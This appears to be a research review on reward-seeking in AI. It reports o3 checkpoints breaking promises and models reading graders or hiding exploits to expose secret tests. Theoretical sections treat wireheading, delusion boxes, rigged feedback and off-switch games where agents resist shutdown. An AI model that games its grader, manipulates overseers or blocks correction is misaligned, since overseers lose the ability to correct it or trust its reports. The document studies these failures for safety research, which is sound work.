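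The grader and users must want different things, because in early trials documents about a single party's preference shifted the models' behaviour by about the same amount whichever party it was. One model's reasoning shows why. The model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions. The measure is the rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users want loops, minus the rate when those preferences are reversed. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. For most results, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), so that shifts near 0 or 100 per cent are not understated.

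They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please graders, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, since the training did shift the gap towards users, but it means changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its sign.

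The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 models, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones against each of the other three parties, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those other gaps should have grown too. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and mixed on the other two.

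Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two roles.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
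|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The belief that its grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it kept its promises even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The checkpoints differed in a similar way on a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

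Training models to cheat had a comparable effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of two models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

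Some behaviour that Højmark and colleagues collect from other evaluations comes closer to seizing the keypad than following a grader's preferences does. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On some sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts.

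The experiment can't establish that late o3 is a reward maximiser in Dewey's sense. A model might care about reward for its own sake, or it might please the grader to stop further training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Everitt's realistic agent would please the grader for the second reason if it knew that low scores lead to modification, and its utility function might not include reward. The two kinds of model would probably behave differently once the grader had no more power over them, since only the one that cares about reward itself would have a reason to keep pleasing the grader.

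### Varied training and reward-seeking

The o3 results come from a single company's run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for questions of this kind. It quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on different training pipelines and models.

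*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking emerges, and hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes it more likely.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they cover 10 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they cover 1,000 kinds, it gets about 10. In both cases, working out what the grader scores highly can help in all 10,000 attempts. This habit may be rare at first, and it takes effort on each task, but more varied tasks give the narrow tricks competing with it fewer chances to earn a reward.

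In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate afterwards. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the minimum variety needed forms a roughly straight line against the initial rarity. If making the reasoning a hundred times rarer means training must be ten times as varied, making it another hundred times rarer requires about another factor of ten. In this model, a low starting probability delays reward-seeking but can't rule it out.

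Narrower training could then explain why Olmo 3 showed no effect, but Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this. A proper test would need two training runs that start from the same model, use the same amount of compute, and differ only in the variety of tasks.

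## What the utility function takes as its input

In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler describes a very capable machine meant to cool the planet. Engineers connect it to thermometers around the world and tell it to minimise the readings, but it may do best by putting the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. In his second example, a machine has to find as many prime numbers as possible, and its utility function reads a counter of the primes found so far. The machine can increase the counter without testing any numbers.

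Neither machine depends on a reward from outside, so taking the reward away doesn't solve the problem. Tyler gave two conditions for resisting wireheading, which means raising the signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. First, the agent must judge any change to its goals by its current goals, as Everitt's realistic agent does. Second, its goals must accurately represent the state of affairs it is supposed to produce. Tyler expected the second condition to cause most of the trouble. For example, a machine whose goal is low thermometer readings can meet the first condition, defending that goal against every change, and still freeze the thermometers.

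He doubted that two quick repairs would work. Walling off the utility function makes the designers an obstacle to what a superintelligent agent wants. Making the agent feel revulsion at changing its own goals gives it a motive to hire someone else to change them.

The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by what their utility functions score. A robot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality scores observations, one that cares only about being happy scores its internal state, and one that just wants to twitch scores its actions. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the universe scores the environment. Tyler's thermometers supply observations, and his counter is part of the machine's internal state. The engineers wanted a cooler planet, which is a state of the environment.

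### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), used one imaginary device, the delusion box, to represent every shortcut an agent could take by altering its own observations. The box sits between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program takes in the real observation, and the agent receives the program's output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. In the heated house, the box would be a unit on the sensor cable that lets the controller replace any reading, including the householder's morning mark.

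Ring and Orseau compared four agents that predict and plan much as AIXI does, with unlimited computing power, but score different things.

| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Writes the shortest sequence that counts as success |
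| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicted correctly | Writes a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reward maximiser has to be fairly sure that the box exists before it will program it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per step it can earn honestly if the box exists. Programming the box is worth more than p per step. Not programming it is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would give the full reward. The agent therefore programs the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not at a lower p. For r = 0.8, this threshold is 0.83.

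The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence, because its score halves with each step of delay. If three faked observations would show success and the real work takes ten steps, the box gives the higher expected score once p exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent gets less utility when it predicts wrongly. It makes many wrong predictions while learning how the real environment works. It makes fewer while learning only that a box exists, because many possible environments contain one and their combined weight is greater than that of the true environment. Once convinced that there is a box, the agent shuts out the real observations, since it might predict any of them wrongly.

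The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has to let real observations through, because an observation it wrote itself can't rule out any hypothesis about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau argued this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They called their results "statements" and "arguments", reserving "theorems" and "proofs" for more rigorous work.

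The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, also scores only its history of actions and observations, but it doesn't delude itself. Scoring observations leads to self-delusion when the agent can manufacture observations that score well, and this agent can't, because observations it manufactured would teach it nothing new. The householder wouldn't want it as a controller, though, because it might leave the heating off on a freezing night to find out what happens to the pipes.

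A deluded agent may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. A reward maximiser with a box already has every reward at 1, so only losing the code that keeps the box running can lower its score. Ring and Orseau argued that, in a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its own program intact. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would find it harder to protect themselves, because their faked observations hide any approaching danger. They might first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and use the box afterwards. A heating controller of any of these kinds would have a reason to stop the householder from unplugging it.

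### Scoring the inferred world

In 2012 Bill Hibbard, who had objected to Dewey's argument about O-maximisers, proposed applying the utility function to the agent's model of the environment, which he called a model-based utility function. For example, if the heating was off overnight and the outdoor sensor reports in the morning that the night was mild, the controller can score that night in three steps.

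1. It infers models from its history. One model, with a weight of 0.9, has a working sensor. The other, with a weight of 0.1, has a sensor that has jammed on "mild".
2. Within each model, it applies the householder's table to the night itself. In the first model the night was mild, which scores 9. In the second the report carries no information, so the chance of cold is still 0.3, and the expected score is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.
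3. It averages over the models: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6.3 = 8.73.

A utility function that took the report at face value would give 9. In general, for a history h,

U(h) = Σ P(q | h) × Σ P(s | h, q) × u(s),

where the first sum runs over the models q, the second over the possible values s of a model's variables, and u is the householder's table.

Suppose this controller has a delusion box for ten nights. As before, each evening's forecast puts the chance of cold at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and deciding well is worth 73 points. The controller could leave the heating off and program the box to replace every forecast and reading with "mild". Under a utility function that scores the reports, this plan would score 90 points.

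The model-based function gives a different result because the history includes the command that programmed the box. Under the model, that programming determines the reports, so they carry no information about the weather and the chance of cold stays at 0.5 every night. If the controller programs the box, the best it can do is heat every night for 6.5 points each time, or 65 in all, so it leaves the box alone.

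The 8 points that the controller would have lost are the value of the forecasts. If the box could alter only a sensor that never affected a decision, both plans would be worth 73 and the controller would be indifferent between them. With a model-based utility function, an agent gains nothing by deluding itself, and it has a reason to avoid doing so when it needs the information it would lose.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) recalled that the agents in his 2012 examples choose not to delude themselves, and offered himself as another example. His model of the world predicts that taking methamphetamine would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife. Because he values both now, he counts that change as a bad consequence and doesn't take the drug. This example fits the first of Tyler's conditions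 better than the second, because the drug would change what Hibbard wants, while the delusion box changes only what the agent sees.

The result depends on the model being accurate. If a pistol is on the table and Hibbard's model represents it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He considered such failures much simpler than wireheading, and they would ruin an agent of any design.

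An accurate model isn't enough either. The designers also have to connect the householder's table to the right variable in the model. If they connect it to "temperature at the hall sensor", even a controller with a flawless model can keep its score high by warming the sensor with a lamp, which is the same trick as in the liquid nitrogen example.

In its account of future AI, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* set reward maximisers aside and assumed a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", citing both Dewey and Hibbard. The two designs differ in what they score. Dewey's formula scores histories of actions and observations, and only some functions of a history track the state of the world.

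### Valuing what one will never perceive

Two years before the delusion box, Peter de Blanc addressed the same question for minds in general. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, his 2009 post on the forum Less Wrong, argues against what he called perceptually determined utility, the view that a mind can only value its own experiences. The argument for this view is that the outside world affects your decisions only through the state of your mind, so when you choose, you can only be comparing experiences you anticipate. By this reasoning, if you say you would die to save others, you must expect enough satisfaction in your last moments to outweigh the rest of your life.

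His answer was that it confuses your present mind with the one you predict you will have. The calculation and all its inputs are in your present mind, but that mind can predict the whole future, including how many people will be alive and how many of them will have ice cream. Any of these predictions can be an input. Your prediction includes the people you would die to save, even though you won't be there to see them survive. Preferences of this kind satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as well as any others.

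A reader contributed a test case in which your best friend is dying and you can choose between two pills. Pill A cures him but leaves you permanently convinced that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The reader expected people to choose A, although B leads to happier experiences.

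A defender of perceptually determined utility can say that choosing B would be unbearable at the moment of choice. Another reader offered a similar defence for the person who dies for others, who might do it to preserve their self-image, and perhaps some people do. But if the defender can posit enough of these momentary pleasures and pains, the doctrine fits any choice and is no longer informative about what people value.

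Tyler raised a different objection. Apart from what it was born with, an agent knows the world only through its senses and its internal state, which one can treat as a set of internal sensors. To apply a utility function to the world, the agent must first reconstruct the world from its perceptions. The world-based functions it can compute are therefore a subset of the perception-based ones.

This is correct, and Hibbard's formula illustrates it. Once the designers have fixed the method of inference and the table, the history determines everything on the formula's right-hand side. So the model-based controller, like every other agent, computes a function of what it has sensed and done.

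The choice between the designs can still matter. Both controllers with the delusion box take the same history as input, yet one gives the plan to use the box 90 points and the other gives it at most 65. Tyler's argument places both functions in one large class, but it gives a designer no reason to pick one member of that class over another.

It also doesn't refute de Blanc's main point, because the two were discussing perceptions at different times. Tyler meant everything available to the agent when it computes a utility, while de Blanc objected to scoring only future experiences. In the pill example, the complete record includes the explanation of what each pill does and the choice that followed, so a function of that record can rank A above B. A function of your final state of mind can't, because by then the pill has replaced what you knew with a false belief.

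For a machine, this is a practical difference between a history and a memory. In Hutter's and Dewey's formulas, actions can only add to the history, but a real controller keeps its record on a chip that it may be able to edit. If its utility function scores the contents of the chip at the end of the ten nights, the controller can program the delusion box and then delete the command, and its final memory will look as if it had ten mild nights. Scoring the whole internal state instead of a single counter doesn't help, because the controller can forge the additional entries too. The controller is safer if it scores the nights it now predicts, regardless of what its memory will contain afterwards.

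One commenter on the 2009 post said that researchers who use perception-based functions generally do so to prove theorems, and gave Hutter's work as an example. In 2011 the same commenter noticed that Dewey, whom de Blanc had advised, used a perception-based function in a paper without theorems, and asked whether de Blanc had changed his mind. The reply was that such functions don't describe human values well.

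### When the model's concepts change

De Blanc conceded that perceptions have one advantage as an input. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent learns, whereas the variables in a model may change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he described an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent replaces its model with a quantum one in which atoms are not fundamental, and which may not refer to them at all, its utility function no longer has an input. De Blanc called the set of things that a model contains its ontology, and he called this problem an ontological crisis.

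He proposed translating states of the new model into the old one. If a function φ maps each new state to an old state, or to a set of probabilities over old states, the agent can score a new state by translating it and applying the old utility function. To find φ, he looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates back, it should get nearly the same probabilities as the new model gives directly. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match. A program adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch small.

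He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell, which had no counterpart, with the old second cell with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as desired.

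If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503, although the programmers never decided that the middle cell was half as good. The number comes from how well the two models predict each other, which may have nothing to do with why the programmers wanted the agent in the second cell. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

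Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a translation is certain to exist. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, as temperature explains the readings of several thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell considered two agents whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and whose latent variables fully explain any connection between those parts. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variables, whatever those are, if and only if it can work out its variable from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent.

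The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one of the main examples. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature quite precisely, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the details of a distant one.

- Whatever connects the two chunks must pass through the second agent's variables, because they explain the whole connection. Both chunks reveal the temperature, so the temperature is part of what connects them, and the second agent's variables must determine it.
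- Conversely, the second agent might simply use the complete state of the first chunk as its variable, or that of the second chunk. Only a variable that can be worked out from each chunk alone survives both choices.

The result is also robust to small errors. In one calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. You can nearly always tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

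This helps de Blanc's agent, since the quantum model must still determine the temperature if it makes the same predictions about two distant chunks of gas and explains their connection. But agents usually change models because the new one predicts something different. In the corridor, for example, three moves from the left end reach the right end in the old model but stop one cell short in the new one, so the theorem doesn't apply to those observations. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. And many things people value may not be natural latents. A householder's comfort may depend on a draught by one chair, which no measurement in another room would reveal.

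One model of a house can lack the information needed to calculate the features in another model of the same house. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)* treats an ontology as a rule that gives every course of events a list of numbers, one for each feature. It defines a linear translation as one that calculates each number in one list as a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the other. Suppose the householder thinks about the average temperature of the house. If the controller's new model has one temperature for each of two equal floors, adding half of each gives the average. If the new model covers only the ground floor, no weighting will give the average for the whole house.

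Builders of learned world models face a version of this problem during training. These models compress camera images into lists of numbers, called a latent space, and predict how the lists will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) includes among the open problems that the latent space shifts during training and that different observations can collapse into the same list. After a shift, the lists that a utility function learned to score may represent different situations. If a heated cold night and a heated mild night collapse into the same list, no utility function can score them 8 and 5, because it must give both the same score.

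One way to avoid this problem is to keep the model from changing. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains a cost function that guides a planner towards a goal, while keeping the image encoder and world model fixed. The cost function's inputs then keep their meaning, but the agent can't add a concept that the encoder and world model lack. De Blanc wanted a translation method because he thought an agent with a fixed ontology would not be very powerful.

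## Agents that learn their utility function

Dewey's O-maximiser and Hibbard's model-based controller both need somebody to write their utility function. If that function is wrong, it stays wrong, and a realistic agent may prevent its user from correcting it. Dewey's 2011 paper therefore proposed another design, the value learner, which is uncertain about which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence.

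### Inferred and uncertain goals before 2011

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which takes the behaviour of someone presumed to act optimally and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. For an environment with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions qualify. In every state, the observed action must lead to at least as much total reward as any other action.

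Too many reward functions pass this test. One that gives zero everywhere always passes, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the rest with a rule of thumb, favouring small rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin. The behaviour doesn't justify that choice, because it fits other reward functions too, just as the heating controller's threshold of one third fits several tables. Their method also returns a single reward function, so it doesn't settle how a machine should act while still unsure which function is right.

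In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Dewey later worked, proposed that an AI should treat its goals as a provisional approximation to something its programmers were trying to describe. The AI would then treat a programmer's statement about the goals as evidence, and would have a reason to accept corrections. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the AI should try to find out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those wishes agree. Yudkowsky described both proposals in prose, without a formula for choosing actions.

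### Dewey's formula

The value learner chooses the action

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ P₁(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁aₜ) × [ Σ P₂(U | a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) × U(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) ],

where the outer sum runs over the ways the history could continue and the inner one over the possible utility functions U. P₁ does the same job as P in the O-maximiser's formula, giving the probability of each complete history. P₂ is the probability that U is the right utility function, given a complete history. For every future it might bring about, the agent works out which utility functions that future's evidence would support, and averages their scores accordingly.

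The expression in square brackets depends only on the history, so it is a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an O-maximiser with an elaborate U. The agent can revise its estimate of what is valuable, but only by a fixed rule, so how well it learns depends on how good that rule is.

Dewey left that rule open. The reader who complained that unfinished parts can hide a design's problems counted two unspecified probability functions in the paper, P₁ and P₂. Specifying P₁ is at least a familiar problem, that of predicting the world from evidence. Dewey's wiki article *value loading*, about a similar formula that scores possible worlds, lists what else is missing. Designers must decide how to represent the utility functions and what it means for one to be correct, such as that it is true or that people believe it. They also need ways to calculate the probability that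 a utility function is correct and to add up different utility functions.

Utility functions are hard to combine in a weighted average because their scales are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one function's scores by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it gives the function ten times the influence on the average.

### A controller that can ask

Suppose the maker of the heating controller doesn't know whether the householder likes a warm bedroom or a cool one. From its experience so far, the controller estimates a 0.6 probability that the householder prefers a warm one. It can also ask the householder, who will answer truthfully, but asking deducts 1 point because it disturbs them.

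| | Householder prefers warm (0.6) | Householder prefers cool (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Heating off | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Ask, then do as the householder says | 9 | 8 | 8.6 |

The controller asks, just as it would consult a forecast that was worth the cost.

The result depends on scoring each future with the beliefs the controller would have there. After the answer "cool", leaving the heating off is worth 9. A controller that kept using its present 60–40 mixture would value that decision at 5.4, and heating after the answer "warm" at 6.8. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 5.4 − 1 = 5.24, less than the 6.8 from heating at once, so it would never ask. Armstrong (2015) described this mistake in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and warned that it is easy to make without noticing.

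### Rigging the answer

Suppose the controller can also send the question to the householder's phone with "warm" as the only available reply. Sending it also subtracts 1 point.

- If P₂ treats the reply "warm" as proof, the controller expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from rigging the question. That beats the 8.6 from asking honestly, so it cheats.
- If P₂ takes into account how the reply came about, a rigged reply is no evidence and the probability of warm stays at 0.6. The controller then expects 6.8 − 1 = 5.8 points from rigging, so it asks honestly.

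Both controllers follow Dewey's formula. The history contains the rigging as well as the reply, but nothing in the formula makes P₂ use it.

Armstrong calls the first controller's behaviour motivated value selection, because its present values influence which values it later acquires. A capable agent could use subtler methods than a missing button. It could question the people most likely to give the convenient answer, wait until they were tired, use leading questions, or bribe them. Curt Welch had described a similar danger in Tyler's Usenet thread. He thought the easiest way to build a value learner would be to implant sensors in people's brains and broadcast their reward signals to the robots, but he added that the robots could block or fake the signals.

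An agent may also avoid learning. In Armstrong's main example, adapted from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard, an agent is evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that if it asks which to value, the answer will be "cake". Asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is not changing its values to match the answer it can predict.

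For ordinary beliefs, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that tomorrow's evidence might lead to. A forecaster who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will point to rain, for example, should already expect rain. Armstrong required the same of values, under the name conservation of expected ethics: no action may change the expected future probability of any utility function. In the house, an honest question meets this requirement because it leaves the agent certain of warm with probability 0.6 and certain of cool with probability 0.4, so the average probability of warm is still 0.6. The rigged question fails because it raises that average to 1.

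Armstrong then found a case that slips through. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right thing is the one it can make less of, it will make just one, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the message leaves the probability of cake at one half. What changes is the probability of cake given that cake is the easy option, which falls from one half to zero. So the requirement has to hold conditionally on every fact h:

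E[P(U is correct | h, a)] = P(U is correct | h) for every U, a and h.

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

His fallback was an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Suppose the controller expects 73 points under its present table u, and the householder wants to install a new table v, under which it would expect 60. When the switch happens, the controller's utility becomes v, minus the expected value of v, plus what it would have expected from u without the switch. Its expected utility at that moment is 60 − 60 + 73 = 73. The controller gains nothing by blocking or causing the switch, so it has no reason to lock the householder out. But it will also give up any amount of what it may value later for a tiny gain under its present table, and it may have no motive to keep the updating mechanism working.

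### Conditions on the learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into two conditions. They define a learning process very broadly, as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history, which is the role of Dewey's P₂. (Their reward functions score whole histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.)

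A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can learn about but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The second heating controller's process is uninfluenceable because it depends on what the householder likes, which a rigged reply doesn't change.

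The difference between the conditions matters in a chess example. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns one if its own side loses. White's winning is the goal with probability one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. (Armstrong's stricter requirement from 2015 does rule this out, since the swap changes the probabilities once the result of the toss is given.)

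Armstrong and colleagues proved that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can be very strange. In one example, a child asks one of two parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parents answer independently. If both would say "banker", the equivalent reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So the theorem gives a designer little reason to settle for unriggability, the weaker condition.

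Riggable learning processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. The first heating controller rigs the question and then heats, which is worth 9 points if the householder likes warmth and 1 point if not. Heating without sending any question is worth 10 or 2 points in the same two cases. The controller therefore gives up a point whatever the householder wants, just to get a reply that it wrote itself. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that an optimal agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do it.

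The experimenters tested the child's choice in a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step from the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step the other way. The father is one step away, the mother is two, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. The experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct.

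| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its correct reward | Correct reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

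The counterfactual agent in the last column uses a fix that works for any learning process. It maximises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, which here is to walk straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling the agent to maximise whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written.

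It can be hard to tell from a description in words whether a process meets the conditions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online introduction to the 2020 paper, illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. An agent that asks a guard at random and adopts the answer is learning properly, although it may learn the wrong thing. A second agent first establishes which guard is truthful and adopts that guard's answer only when it is certain. This agent can avoid ever becoming certain, or use the delay to force the truthful guard to give a convenient answer, even though its method sounds more careful.

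A commenter on that introduction objected that even an uninfluenceable process can make an agent manipulate its teacher. If the process always selects a reward function that counts the teacher's smiles, nothing the agent does can change the selection, and the agent will drug the teacher to produce smiles. The objection is right, because the conditions stop an agent from tampering with the choice of a reward function but not from satisfying a bad one in a harmful way. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so meeting the conditions would require designers to get a great deal right in advance.

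### Rewards as evidence

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of the householder's marks. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, they proposed an agent that treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of as the thing to maximise. They showed that if such an agent takes every reward at face value, it values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does. A controller that treats a mark of 10 as proof that the night was worth 10 will therefore still seize the keypad to give itself high marks.

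Their solution compares two predictions of the mark. Prediction B comes from the controller's model of the world, including its sensors and the keypad. Prediction C comes from its beliefs about the householder's preferences, and gives the mark that an honest householder would enter. The controller may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that could result. If it heats the house and leaves the keypad alone, both give a probability of 0.6 for a 10 and 0.4 for a 2. If it takes over the keypad, B gives a probability of 1 for a 10 while C still gives 0.6, so that action is not permitted. Everitt and Hutter proved that the value of each permitted action is its expected utility under the controller's present beliefs about the householder, so forging marks can't raise it. In this example, the value is 6.8 for heating and 5.4 for not heating.

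One of their examples is a chess agent that assigns probability 2/3 to the goal of avoiding a loss and 1/3 to the goal of losing. Without the constraint, it loses on purpose and sets its reward to 1, which it treats as proof that losing was the goal. With the constraint, the expected value of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it keeps playing.

With this method, designers don't have to list the ways of cheating or find the part of a neural network that represents the state of the sensors. They do need B and C to agree whenever the sensors are working, which Everitt and Hutter could arrange only in small cases, by starting from a few states known to be honest. The proof also covers only one action and one reward. The test is so strict that no action passes if a visiting child might type random marks whatever the controller does. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action passes,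 and leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough.

They point out that the evidence could be a person's actions or advice instead of a number. Inverse reinforcement learning then fits the same framework and carries the same risk that the agent will manipulate the evidence to support an easier goal.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if unobserved. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues made the person a participant in a design they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, explains in his summary that the human can do better than simply acting well by choosing actions that teach the robot more. The robot alternates between learning and helping, and has to decide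 how much of each to do. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

The related off-switch game models whether such a robot would let people turn it off. Suppose the heating controller is considering a new schedule that it estimates is worth 4 points with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Running the schedule has an expected value of 0.4, and switching itself off is worth 0. The controller can also wait and let the householder decide. If the householder always decides correctly, the bad schedule never runs, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The controller waits because it is uncertain about the schedule's value, even though no rule requires it to obey.

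If the householder decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is still worth 1.52 and the controller still waits. But if the controller were 95 per cent sure that the schedule is good, going ahead would be worth 3.55 and waiting only 2.99, so it would go ahead without giving the householder a chance to stop it. If that 95 per cent comes from a bad prior and the householder in fact hates the schedule, the controller prevents correction exactly when correction is needed. Ryan Carey objected to the design on these grounds, arguing that an off switch is a last resort for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having correct beliefs about the reward.

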